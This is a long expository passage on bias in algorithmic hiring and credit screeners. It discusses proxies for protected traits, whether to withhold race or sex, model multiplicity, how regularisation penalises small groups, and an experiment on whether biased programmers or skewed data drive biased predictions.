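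Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a screener to predict which applicants the firms had called back. They could reduce the gender score to about 0.7 without making this screener less accurate, but further deletions reduced its accuracy. Because callbacks are recruiters' decisions, some of the lost accuracy may have been accuracy in predicting recruiters' prejudices. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily show how far an employer can hide gender without losing useful information. The lowest gender scores may also understate how much gender information remained, because the researchers didn't retrain the language model after each deletion. A new model might have found clues that the old one didn't use.

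Software can add clues to an applicant's gender that the applicant never supplied. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, asked several language models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-matching profiles. They paired each profile with 40 names, so that the same qualifications appeared under male and female, German and Turkish names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with neutral ones. Simple classifiers could still reliably distinguish résumés written for men from those written for women, because the models had chosen slightly different neutral words for each. Signs of ethnicity were much weaker. An employer who anonymises résumés written this way may therefore still leave a trace of gender, which the model added because of the applicant's name.

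A screener will use such clues only if they help predict the outcome, for instance because recruiters called back fewer women than equally qualified men.

### Gillis and Spiess on controlling inputs

If removing race isn't enough, one could also remove the features most closely related to it. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) tried this with mortgages. Gillis and Spiess built a simulated population from 1990 Boston mortgage application records. They trained a model to predict default using 2,000 borrowers with about 50 variables each, then applied it to 2,000 new borrowers.

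When the model could use race, the distribution of predicted risk differed between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. Most of that difference remained after race was removed. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. In a large dataset, many features that are each only weakly related to race can together carry a lot of information about it.

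The simulation is weaker evidence about proxies than it may appear, because Gillis and Spiess had to invent the defaults and assumed that race had no effect on default beyond the borrowers' other characteristics. Removing race could therefore hardly have changed much. The remaining gap may also reflect real differences in risk between the simulated groups, in which case it would be a disparity but not bias. The simulation does show that a regulator who confirms that race is not among the inputs learns very little about how the scores will differ by race.

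Gillis and Spiess object to allowing only features with a sensible connection to the outcome. They argue that people don't know what causes loan default, so a regulator would have to rely on intuition, whereas the purpose of machine learning is to find predictors from the data. Employers have much the same problem. A hiring manager may think that commuting distance has an obvious connection to turnover and that the choice of web browser has none, but neither judgment shows how much each feature reveals about race.

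Gillis and Spiess see one advantage in software. A builder can guarantee that a model never received a customer's race, but no one can prove that a mortgage broker who met the customer ignored it. They doubt that this guarantee matters much to anyone who cares about the resulting prices, and they recommend testing a model's outputs instead.

### When a feature means different things for different groups

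Withholding race or sex can also increase bias, most easily when a feature is somebody's opinion. Many colleges ask for letters of recommendation, and Kleinberg and colleagues cite research suggesting that teachers' biases follow both race and gender. A biased letter does less harm as a feature than as an outcome variable, because the trainer compares letters with students' later grades and can learn how well letters predict grades. But without data on each student's race or sex, it has to give letters the same weight for everyone.

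Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that wants to predict which of its salespeople will sell the most. The managers rate men sensibly but give every woman the lowest rating. In a simplified version, suppose the firm has 100 men and 100 women. Half of each group are strong and make 10 sales a month, and the others make 6. The outcome variable is sales, and the rating is the only feature apart from sex.

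| Workers (50 in each row) | Actual sales | Manager's rating | Score without sex | Score with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong men | 10 | high | 10 | 10 |
| Weak men | 6 | low | 7.3 | 6 |
| Strong women | 10 | low | 7.3 | 8 |
| Weak women | 6 | low | 7.3 | 8 |

Without the column for sex, the trainer assigns all 150 people with low ratings the same prediction, their average of 7.3 sales. The model then predicts average sales of 8.7 for men and 7.3 for women, although the two groups sell equally well. With the column, the trainer can account for the fact that a low rating predicts lower sales for men but not for women. The predictions then average 8 for both groups, which removes the bias.

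The firm benefits too. Suppose it gives its best clients to the 100 people with the highest scores and breaks ties at random. Adding sex to the model raises the number of women selected from about 33 to 50, and the average sales of the people selected from 8.7 to 9. The model still can't distinguish strong women from weak ones, because the managers never recorded the difference.

All of this depends on sales being the outcome. If the builders used the trainer to predict the managers' ratings instead, giving it the column for sex would produce a screener that predicts a low rating for every woman. Withholding sex would reduce the harm in that case, at least if no other feature revealed it. So whether to withhold a protected trait depends on whether the mismeasurement is in a feature or in the outcome variable. A builder who suspects that the outcome is mismeasured has little reason to expect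 that giving the model the trait will help.

### The college-admissions simulation

*Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) used data from the US Department of Education's National Education Longitudinal Study to test the effect of withholding race. The study followed a nationally representative sample of eighth-graders from 1988 until their mid-twenties. The test included the 4,274 white and 469 Black participants who had attended a four-year college and answered the survey in 2000.

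The features described the students in high school and included test scores, grades and hours of extracurricular activity. The models predicted whether a student's college grade point average would fall below 2.75, roughly a B-minus. Averages fell below that level for 18% of the white students and 31% of the Black students.

The researchers compared three ways of predicting this. The race-blind model did not use race. For the race-adjusted model, they first altered the high-school data so that Black and white students had the same average on every feature. The race-aware model used the original data and the students' race. In each case, the imaginary college ranked Black and white applicants on separate lists and chose how far down each list to go. It could admit more Black students by going further down their list, but this usually meant admitting more students with low grades.

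To compare the models fairly, one can fix the share of admitted students whose grades fall below 2.75. At 14%, the results were:

| Model | Black share of admitted students |
|---|---|
| Race-blind | 7% |
| Race-adjusted | 11% |
| Race-aware | 19% |

The race-aware model did better because test scores and other features predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. It correctly placed some Black students in the safest tenth of applicants, while the race-blind model placed the same students in the second-riskiest tenth. The race-blind model therefore turned away some Black students who would have done well and accepted others who did badly. Equalising the averages helped less because it adjusted the level of each feature but still interpreted a given score the same way for both groups.

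This is good evidence that blinding can do harm, but the size of the effect may be different in hiring. Even with the race-blind model, the college used race in its decisions, because it kept two lists, so the 7% is not what a college that ignored race throughout would have admitted. The race-aware result is also well above the Black share of the sample, about 10%, so it reflects a deliberate choice to go far down one list as well as better predictions.

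The sample raises further doubts. Every student in it had got into a four-year college, so it provides no evidence about applicants whom all such colleges rejected. The students attended different colleges, where the same average may represent different achievements. The race-aware model had fewer than 500 Black students to learn a separate pattern from, though that is still far more than the Fortune 500 company in Li and colleagues' study could have supplied.

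Grades are also a better outcome than the supervisors' ratings that many employers rely on. A race-aware model trained on those ratings would reproduce any racial bias in them.

### Adjusting the decision and leaving the inputs alone

Rambachan and colleagues generalized the lesson of the simulation. They imagine an employer who builds the model, makes the hiring decisions and wants to hire more people from a disadvantaged group. They prove that, under their assumptions, this employer should train the same model as one who cares only about output, though many people would expect the models to differ.

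Let θ be an applicant's expected productivity, given everything known about them, including their group. The employer gives each group a weight ψ, which is larger for the group it wants to help, and counts each person hired as worth ψ × θ. With a fixed number of places, it does best by hiring the people for whom this product is highest. That amounts to hiring an applicant when

θ ≥ c / ψ

where c is the level at which the places run out. If c is 80, ψ is 1 for the advantaged group and 1.25 for the disadvantaged group, the cut-offs are 80 and 64.

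The weight ψ changes the cut-off but does not affect the estimate of θ. An employer that cares about equity still needs to know which members of each group are the most productive, and withholding a useful feature from the model makes that harder. Rambachan and colleagues use the term "equity irrelevance" for the idea that a preference for equity should affect how an employer uses the predictions, but not how it trains the model.

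They extend the result to biased records, using performance reviews as an example. The employer should train the model that predicts the reviews most accurately, then adjust the predictions for any bias it believes the reviewers have. If it thinks reviewers undervalue women by 5 points, it can add 5 points to women's predictions. Discarding the reviews makes sense only if the employer believes they contain no information about productivity.

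This reasoning is sound but limited. A firm's own records can't separate prejudice from performance, so the employer must supply the 5 points from outside knowledge or guesswork. The model also assumes that the training data are a random sample of all applicants, which rules out selective labels. Finally, it assumes agreement about what productivity is, as Rambachan and colleagues stress, so the theorem doesn't help a builder who has chosen the wrong outcome variable.

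They reach a different conclusion for employers who can't be trusted. If a regulator forbids the use of group membership, a prejudiced employer without an algorithm has a reason to consider every other characteristic it can find, including those it thinks irrelevant to the job, because they help it screen out the group. Restricting the permitted characteristics limits this but also makes honest employers' predictions worse. In their model, this trade-off disappears if employers use algorithms and disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule. The regulator can then allow any feature that predicts the outcome.

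Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, show when withholding an input can be justified. In part of their analysis, a regulator controls only the inputs, and somebody else builds the most accurate model from them. The regulator wants low error rates for both groups and a small difference between those rates, and may give these aims any relative weight. If the model may use group membership, banning any other input that is relevant to the decision makes every such regulator worse off. If the model may not use group membership, some regulators will do best to ban an input such as test scores.

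The sales firm shows why. Without a column for sex, the rating makes predictions much more accurate for men than for women. A regulator who bans the rating leaves everyone with a score of 8. The predictions are then equally inaccurate for both groups, and women get half of the best clients on average, but the average sales of the people selected fall from 8.7 to 8. A regulator who cares enough about equal treatment might accept that. But if the model may use sex, it can keep the rating for men and ignore it for women, and nobody has to make the sacrifice. (*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) supplies a statistical test of whether completely excluding an input is the best choice for a given set of data.)

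### Reasons to keep a predictive fact out

Both remedies face legal obstacles. A screener that gives two otherwise identical applicants different scores because of their sex risks counting as disparate treatment, even if its builders wanted to undo unfair ratings. A 1991 amendment to Title VII also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that courts would be very uncomfortable with explicit use of race, but suggest that this discomfort may be a mistake for algorithms. Employers must still obey current law, which puts them closer to the situation in which Liang and colleagues find that banning an input can be right.

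Giving the trainer a person's race or sex means recording it, which raises a separate privacy problem. Applicants have good reason to hesitate to tell a possible employer their ethnicity, and those who decline leave gaps in the data. Gillis and Spiess mention proposals that would use the protected trait during training but produce a finished rule without it, so only past workers would have to disclose it. This approach can stop a feature from gaining weight merely because it stands in for race. But it can't solve the problem at the sales firm, where a low rating should count against men but not women, because a rule that doesn't include sex must treat equal ratings alike.

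Some people would object to a model using certain facts even if the law allowed it and applicants volunteered them. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that software can sort people into new categories unrelated to any protected trait and still be unfair, for instance when the sorting reinforces social inequality. An applicant rejected for living in a poor district may have a reasonable complaint even if the district predicts turnover equally well for every race. Rambachan and colleagues' theorem can't answer this complaint, because it assumes that fairness depends only on who gets hired and how productive they are. Someone who thinks fairness also depends on the grounds on which an employer judges people rejects that assumption.

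The same intuition can be a reason to use more information. Kleinberg and colleagues compare two college applicants who both score 1,100 on the SAT, an admissions test. One comes from a rich suburb of Chicago with some of the country's best schools, and the other from a neighbourhood with a median family income below $20,000 and one of the city's highest murder rates. A model without data on their circumstances must treat the two scores as equal achievements, which many people would also call unfair.

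Withholding a fact on moral grounds may also fail to help the people it is meant to protect. Many American cities and states have stopped employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which employers seemed less willing to hire Black applicants after such a rule took effect, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. Those human employers could often infer race from a name, but a trainer without names would need other proxies, such as neighbourhood or school. An employer can check whether the trainer uses them by training the model with and without the criminal record and comparing the scores.

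## How far the design choices fix the finished model

Two teams could choose the same outcome variable, training data and candidate features and still build different screeners, because they used different learning methods or settings or because of chance in the fitting. Such differences would be a difficulty for Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that a screener follows mechanically from the choices people make.

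### Equally accurate models that pick different people

In a hypothetical example, 10 men and 10 women apply for 10 places, and half of each group would do the job well. Two screeners each judge 16 of the 20 applicants correctly.

| | Suitable men picked (of 5) | Unsuitable men picked (of 5) | Suitable women picked (of 5) | Unsuitable women picked (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
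| Screener B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Screener A picks 7 men and 3 women, and screener B picks 5 of each. The employer gets 8 suitable people either way. Accuracy measures how many mistakes a screener makes, not whom they affect, so it gives no reason to prefer either screener.

The same records can produce two different screeners. Suppose the records include years of unbroken employment and a skills test score, and the two predict performance equally well. One screener could rely mainly on the employment record and another on the test. A training algorithm that maximises accuracy will give more weight to whichever measure predicts slightly better in the rows it uses, and which rows it uses partly depends on chance.

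*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) uses its title term for equally accurate models that differ in their predictions or internals. Internals can matter even when the predictions agree. In an example the paper cites, two credit models make identical predictions, but one bases them on gender and the other on income and tax payments.

Much of this variety comes from familiar choices. Black, Raghavan and Barocas take the outcome variable as given and list features, training rows and type of model among the sources of multiplicity. Some variety remains even when all of those are fixed, which is awkward for Kleinberg and colleagues. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) points out that training is almost always partly random. The software may draw a random subset of the rows or work through them in random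 order. A number called the random seed determines the subset or order, and a builder rarely has a reason to prefer one seed to another.

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model selects one group at a lower rate than another, there is almost always an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. They call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm, after the "less discriminatory alternative" that a plaintiff can put forward in a US disparate impact case.

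Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out how much room there is for one. They define a screener's usefulness as the share of suitable applicants it picks, minus λ times the share of unsuitable applicants it picks. The number λ expresses how much the employer minds a bad pick. Suppose group 1 has a larger share of suitable people than group 2. Then a selection with equal rates for both groups, and no loss of usefulness, exists exactly when the screener's usefulness is at most

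1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (b₁ − b₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable applicants, and b₁ and b₂ are the shares of each group who are suitable.

Suppose 100 men apply, of whom 50 are suitable, and 100 women, of whom 40 are, with λ equal to 1. A perfect screener picks 50 men and 40 women and has a usefulness of 1. The way to equalise the selection rates with the smallest loss is to add 10 unsuitable women, which lowers usefulness by 10/110, or about 0.09. The formula gives the same result, 1 − (100/110) × 0.1, or about 0.91. Real screeners are far from perfect. One that picks 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the others has a usefulness of only 0.6, so there is plenty of room to close the gap between its selection rates without making it less useful.

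This result covers every possible selection from a list of people whose suitability is already known, and no employer has such a list. Laufer and colleagues warn that the result doesn't mean models with small gaps are available or easy to find. But it does refute the excuse that narrowing a gap must reduce accuracy.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue that multiplicity can grow as models improve, even though better models make fewer errors on which they could differ. A flexible model draws a more intricate boundary between the people it accepts and rejects, so more people fall near a part of the boundary that another training run would shift. Those it rejects could reasonably ask why they should accept a decision that an equally good model would have reversed. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals (2024)* examines that complaint for employment under Canadian anti-discrimination law.

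### What retraining changes in practice

An invented comparison of screeners, like the one above, can show a gap of any size. Laufer and colleagues measured how much chance matters in two public datasets, one used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year and the other to predict creditworthiness. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions, changing only the random seed or the random sample of training rows. They then simulated a firm that trains up to 100 versions and keeps the one with the smallest gap between two groups' selection rates. The table compares that version with the average one on income records not used in the search.

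| Type of model | What varied | Change in selection gap (percentage points) | Change in usefulness | How often the search found the version with the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

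A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, a logistic regression adds up weighted features to estimate a probability, and a random forest combines many trees. Only the random forest's gap shrank without any loss of usefulness, and it shrank by at most a percentage point. None of the reductions was statistically significant on the credit data, a much smaller dataset that had little gap to begin with.

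The last column is relevant to judging a builder by the alternatives it rejected. With the random forest, the firm usually rejected a version that would have had a smaller gap. It could not have known this, because it could compare the versions only on the records it had.

A sceptic can always say that the next model might have been better. Hays and colleagues give firms a rule for when to stop looking. The expected benefit of training one more model is the chance that it beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. A firm knows neither number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After t models, with confidence 1 − δ, the chance of an improvement is at most

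1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

For 101 models and 95% confidence, this comes to 7.3%. The improvement can't be larger than the remaining gap, so if the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, one more model will reduce it by at most 0.73 points on average. The firm stops once this figure is too small to justify the cost of another training run. The ceiling is deliberately cautious because it has to hold even if the firm is unlucky, and whenever it decides to stop.

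Hays and colleagues tested three types of model on income, census employment and mortgage data. After they had trained about 60 models, each additional one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a per cent, and in several cases the gains were tiny before the tenth. They suggest that a firm that reaches this point should work on other parts of the model's development.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, suggest why retraining achieves so little. If 6 of 10 applicants are qualified and there are 5 places, there are 60 ways to pick 4 qualified people and 1 unqualified one (15 ways to choose the four, times 4 for the fifth). All 60 are equally good for the employer, but a set of equally accurate models may produce only a few of them. In a case study of healthcare places, they found that sampling many good models missed many less discriminatory selections, and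 that the same people kept losing out. They attribute this to the sampling methods, to always selecting the top scorers, and to shared features and training data, which can make every good model rate some qualified people as poor risks.

That last cause supports the view of Kleinberg and colleagues. If the file contains nothing that distinguishes a strong applicant from weak ones, changing the random seed will not help the model identify that applicant. Someone has to add a feature or collect different records.

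None of these searches used hiring records, and Laufer and colleagues say studies of real employment are still needed. Employers often have far fewer records than the researchers did. Hays and colleagues trained on samples drawn from 3,000 records, whereas the Fortune 500 company in *Hiring as Exploration* had hired only about 530 people in more than three years. Fewer records leave more models tied for best, so chance could matter more in hiring. They also make it harder to tell which of the tied models has the smallest gap. If a firm measures the gap for 100 models on 50 people and picks the model with the smallest, that result will mostly reflect chance.

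### Two models from one company's records

Changing the learning method can have a much larger effect. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li and colleagues compared the standard model described earlier with one designed to take chances on unfamiliar candidates. The standard model selected fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interview than the company's recruiters did.

A standard model picks the applicants with the best predicted chance of being hired. If it has few records of a certain kind of applicant and those few did badly, it will stop picking such people, and the firm will never find out whether the early cases were typical. Li and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler who plays only the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, so gamblers need to use some plays to test other machines.

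Their second model therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × B

B measures how unusual an applicant's features are compared with those in the training data, giving more weight to differences in features that varied little among past cases. The multiplier 1.96 sets the score near the top of the plausible range for the applicant's chance, so the model ranks people by an optimistic estimate instead of a central one.

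Suppose the only feature is whether someone has a theatre degree, and 20 of 2,000 past interviewees had one. The formula for B then gives the next theatre graduate a bonus of about 0.44 and anyone else a bonus below 0.01. A theatre graduate with a predicted chance of 5% would outrank an applicant without the degree whose predicted chance is 20%. After the firm has interviewed 180 more theatre graduates, the bonus falls to about 0.13. If those graduates did poorly, the predicted chance for theatre graduates falls too, and the model stops picking them. Li and colleagues' real model used many features, including race, ethnicity and gender.

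Both models began with the same predictions, based on data about 2,617 people the company had interviewed in 2016 and 2017. Li and colleagues ran them on the 39,947 applications that arrived from January 2018 to April 2019. After every 100 applicants, they added the results of each model's picks to its training data and retrained it. They could add results only for picks the company had interviewed, so both models learned more slowly than they would have in real use.

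| | Recruiters | Standard model | Model with uncertainty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those picked | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| White share | 34% | 40% | 33% |
| Asian share | 57% | 56% | 43% |
| Share of women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Estimated share who would be hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of the applicants. The recruiters and the standard model picked them at below-average rates. The model with the bonus picked them at well above the average rate, although nobody had programmed it to increase diversity.

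The shares of each group are counts, but the bottom row is an estimate, because the company interviewed only about 5% of applicants and nobody knows how the others would have done. Li and colleagues approached this problem in three ways.

The researchers first looked only at people whom the company had interviewed. They built a model that imitated the recruiters' choices and compared the top half of its ranking with that of each hiring model. The company had hired about 17% of the people whom only the standard model ranked in the top half, against 7% of those whom only the imitation ranked there. The model with the bonus did about as well against the imitation as the standard model did.

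The first method could mislead if recruiters had already screened out the worst applicants. The second method, which produced the figures in the table, uses interviewed applicants to represent similar applicants who were not interviewed. If a model would have picked every applicant of some type, but recruiters interviewed only 1 in 20 of them, each interviewed person counts as 20. This works only if recruiters did not act on useful facts missing from the file, which is plausible here for the reasons given earlier. It also requires that every type of applicant the models picked had some chance of an interview, which Li and colleagues found to be the case.

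The third method relies on the company's random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient recruiters. Some applicants got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Among these borderline applicants, the company hired 8.5% of those the model with the bonus scored high and 6.3% of those it scored low. For the standard model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain either. The evidence on race is clearer for the standard model, where 14% of the low scorers in this group were Black or Hispanic, compared with 4% of the high scorers.

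The drop from 32% to 27% may be a result of exploring, at least at first. But the running estimates over the 16 months are noisy, and by the end the two models' estimated hiring rates were essentially the same. When each model ranked the people the company had interviewed and picked its top half, the two agreed on 61% of them. The company had hired 8% of those only the standard model picked and 11% of those only the model with the bonus picked. This is the closest case in actual hiring data to two similarly good models with very different effects on groups.

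Li and colleagues also removed race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the bonus. The Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%, and its estimated hiring rate fell slightly. The largest change, which few people would have predicted, was a rise in the Asian share from 43% to 63%, while the white share fell from 33% to 23%. Asian applicants were common in these records, so including race had lowered their bonus. Without it, their less common education and work histories counted for more. The model also had to give a degree from a highly ranked school the same weight for every group, which helped Asian applicants.

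Li and colleagues also tested whether the standard model could reach the same diversity with a quota, which required the picks in each batch of 100 applicants to match the make-up of the applicant pool. The estimated hiring rate was only about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute this to timing, because good minority applicants don't arrive at an even pace and the quota model picked about one per batch regardless.

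The bonus doesn't guarantee any group a place. In simulations where Black applicants' chances of being hired rose steadily during 2018, the model with the bonus detected the change much sooner than the standard one. When a minority group's chances fell instead, it sharply cut the number of applicants it picked from that group.

This is the most damaging evidence against the premise that outcome, data and features settle the result. The two models started with the same outcome, data and features, and even the same predictions, yet one picked nearly six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants as the other. The difference had little to do with chance. It came from the bonus, which someone wrote into the scoring formula and which anyone can find there.

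### Settings that cost small groups more

Builders also choose settings that look purely technical. Some of these give up a little accuracy on rare cases for a simpler, steadier or cheaper model, and rare cases are more common in small groups. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2021 that bias therefore comes from such choices as well as from data.

Regularisation is the most common example. It penalises large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. Suppose two credentials each add 10 points to performance, and the records show this correctly. Among past workers, 400 have the first credential, which younger workers usually hold, and only 20 have the second, which older workers usually hold. Nobody has both. The trainer minimises the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of either 20 times the square of each weight (ridge) or 400 times its absolute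 size (lasso).

For a credential that n people hold, ridge gives a weight of 10 × n/(n + 20), and lasso gives 10 − 200/n, or zero if that is negative.

| Credential | Holders in the records | True worth | Weight with ridge | Weight with lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common among younger workers | 400 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Common among older workers | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The older applicants still lose 5 or 10 points they deserve, even though the outcome variable is sound, the records are accurate and both credentials are among the candidate features. Rescaling every column to the same spread first, as many programs do, would change this. Ridge would then shrink both credentials' weights by the same proportion, though lasso would still shrink the rare credential's weight more. A builder who accepts the program's default may never learn that it affected older applicants.

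Early stopping has a similar effect. Many training algorithms adjust a model's weights in small steps, and builders stop them early to avoid fitting chance patterns in the data. If each step removes 20% of the remaining error in the common credential's weight, it removes only 1% for the rare credential, because a twentieth as many people hold it. After 20 steps, the common credential has a weight of 9.9 and the rare one 1.8.

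Compression reduces the computation needed to run a finished model, for instance by deleting the weights that matter least. In this example, deleting the common credential's weight would add 40,000 to the total squared error, while deleting the rare credential's weight would add only 2,000. A program that chooses weights to delete by their effect on total error will delete the rare credential's weight.

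These settings don't always hurt the smaller group. They shrink the effects of rare features towards zero, so if the 20 holders of the rare credential had performed badly, the same penalty would have protected later applicants who hold it. That protection would often have been right if the records were noisy, because twenty people can do badly by chance. A builder who removes the penalty to help small groups will make those groups' scores more erratic.

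The arithmetic shows that the effect is possible, but not how large it is in hiring tools. Laufer and colleagues' results concern the choice of method more than its settings. Of the three types of model they tried, the random forest was the most useful on both datasets but also had the widest gap between groups, so an employer choosing on performance alone would have ended up with the largest disparity. The standard model in *Hiring as Exploration* used a lasso penalty, which could have reduced the weight of features that were rare among past interviewees. Retraining it with weaker penalties would show whether this contributed to the low share of Black and Hispanic applicants.

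### Can the claim be false?

Kleinberg and colleagues already count the training procedure among the design choices, and it includes the learning method, its settings and the random seed, all of which people choose. Their list of possible sources of a disparity includes a screening rule that "fails to optimize for a given outcome". In their decomposition, the training term includes any disparity that fitting the model adds.

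Tracing bias to human choices is a fair description of where to look, since a penalty is a number in a file and an uncertainty bonus is a term in a formula. But it stretches the word "choice". Black, Raghavan and Barocas distinguish random decisions, which someone has deliberately left to chance, from arbitrary ones, which people make without thought and perhaps without knowing that there was anything to decide. A default seed or a default rescaling is usually arbitrary in this sense. It is still a human choice, but the person who made it may have had no reason that a court could examine.

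As noted earlier, the category of design choices is so wide that the claim is true almost by definition. Suppose a firm retrains its screener with 1,000 seeds. If the share of women among those selected ranges from 20% to 60%, the training procedure is responsible, and that is also a design choice. If the share never moves, the other design choices are responsible. Both results fit the claim, so no pattern of scores could count against it.

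The remaining testable claim is only that someone who reruns the stored procedure on the stored data with the stored seed should get the same screener. If they don't, something outside the recorded choices affected the result. Passing this test would show that the records are complete, but not which choices matter.

A narrower claim would be more useful, though it could easily be false. It covers only screeners that share an outcome variable, training data and candidate features, and whose scores are straightforward predictions of that outcome. Among those that predict the outcome about equally well, the gap between groups should vary much less than it does when someone changes the outcome, the data or the features.

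So far, the evidence on seeds and random samples supports the claim. Varying them changed the gaps in Laufer and colleagues' income data by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points. In the hospital data, replacing cost with chronic illness as the outcome, while keeping the same training procedure, raised the Black share of high-risk patients by 12.6 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things in different populations. The evidence on methods and settings is weaker, and the random forest's wide gap is a reason for doubt. *Hiring as Exploration* is not a counterexample, because the claim covers only straightforward predictions and the paper's score adds an uncertainty bonus. The paper shows that the claim would fail without that restriction.

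Researchers could test the narrower claim with one employer's records. They could train several hundred screeners to predict the same outcome, using different random seeds, methods and penalties, then discard the noticeably less accurate ones and record how much the share of women selected varies among the rest. They could repeat this with a different outcome, such as length of stay instead of managers' ratings, and again with different records and features. If the share varied as much within each set of screeners as between the sets, the claim would be false for that employer. The claim is most likely to fail at firms with few past workers, where many different screeners fit the records equally well.

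## Prejudiced programmers or skewed data: what studies of developers show

People who trace a biased screening tool to human choices may mean one of two things. The developers may be prejudiced and pass their prejudices on to the tool. Or they may be no more prejudiced than anyone else but let skewed data through by making ordinary choices, such as using data they already have. The skew may still come from someone's prejudice, such as that of a supervisor who gave women unfairly low ratings, but that person had no part in building the software.

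The two accounts call for different remedies. If the bias comes from prejudiced builders, an employer should scrutinize whom it hires as engineers. But replacing the whole team could produce much the same screener if the bias comes from ordinary choices of outcome, training data and candidate features.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the two accounts against each other. They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers each to write an algorithm that predicts people's maths performance from the biographical facts on a job application. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 new people, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

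Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task was a graded homework assignment. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers online, who averaged 3.9 years of experience. Of all the engineers, 71% were men and about 5% were Black or Latino.

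The data came from an OECD survey that tests adults' maths skills. Everyone in the survey had taken the test, so the researchers could check the predictions against the men's and women's actual scores. No employer can do this for the people it rejected.

The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups.

| Group | Training data | Help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skewed | None |
| 2 | Representative | None |
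| 3 | Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased |
| 4 | Skewed | The reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on correcting skewed samples |

In their registered plan for the experiment, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the skewed file as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at maths. The 20,000 people in the test were representative whichever file an engineer had received. Engineers with the skewed file were therefore in the position of a firm whose past hires don't resemble its applicants.

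The researchers also varied the rewards. Students had to reach a certain accuracy to pass and earned extra credit for doing better, and the researchers randomly set both the pass mark and the value of the extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. The test included applicants who were identical except for their gender, so the researchers could see whether gender alone changed a prediction.

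The training data mattered most. Engineers with the representative file produced less biased predictions, and a third of that benefit arose because they worked longer on their algorithms and responded more strongly to the rewards. According to Cowgill and colleagues, an extra hour achieves more with good data, so people are more willing to put it in. The one-third estimate is less certain than the main result, because the researchers assigned the files at random but the engineers decided how long to work.

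Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased algorithms than other engineers. The test measures how readily people associate men with careers and women with family.

This evidence weakens the prejudiced-programmer account but doesn't refute it. About 115 of the engineers were women, or roughly 30 in each group, and only about 20 were Black or Latino, so the experiment could easily have missed small differences. It also paid engineers to be accurate about a representative population, so a prejudiced engineer who marked women down would have lost marks or money. The same engineer might lose nothing at a firm that tests its screener on its own skewed records.

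### Shared mistakes

Engineers from the same demographic group, particularly the same gender, did tend to make similar errors, so averaging the predictions of two men reduced error less than averaging those of a man and a woman.

The arithmetic is simple if the two algorithms are equally accurate. Let σ² be the variance of each one's errors and ρ the correlation between them. The variance of the averaged prediction's errors is then

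σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

If two algorithms' errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging their predictions reduces this to 9.5 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.8, and to 8.4 points when the correlation is 0.4. But if both algorithms underrate women by 5 points, their average does too, because averaging can't remove an error they share.

According to a corrected report by VentureBeat, a technology news site, individual engineers in the experiment were about equally biased, but men were more likely to make the same errors as each other. People can easily mistake this for a finding that men write more biased code. VentureBeat had misinterpreted the results in its original headline and text.

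### Why warnings helped so little

The reminder made the algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their predictions less scattered. It did little to reduce errors that consistently went against one group. The technical paper explained standard corrections for skewed samples, which give more weight to underrepresented kinds of people or add artificial examples of them. Engineers who understood this advice did reduce bias, though they may have been better engineers to begin with. Most of those given the paper didn't understand it, and as a whole their group's algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

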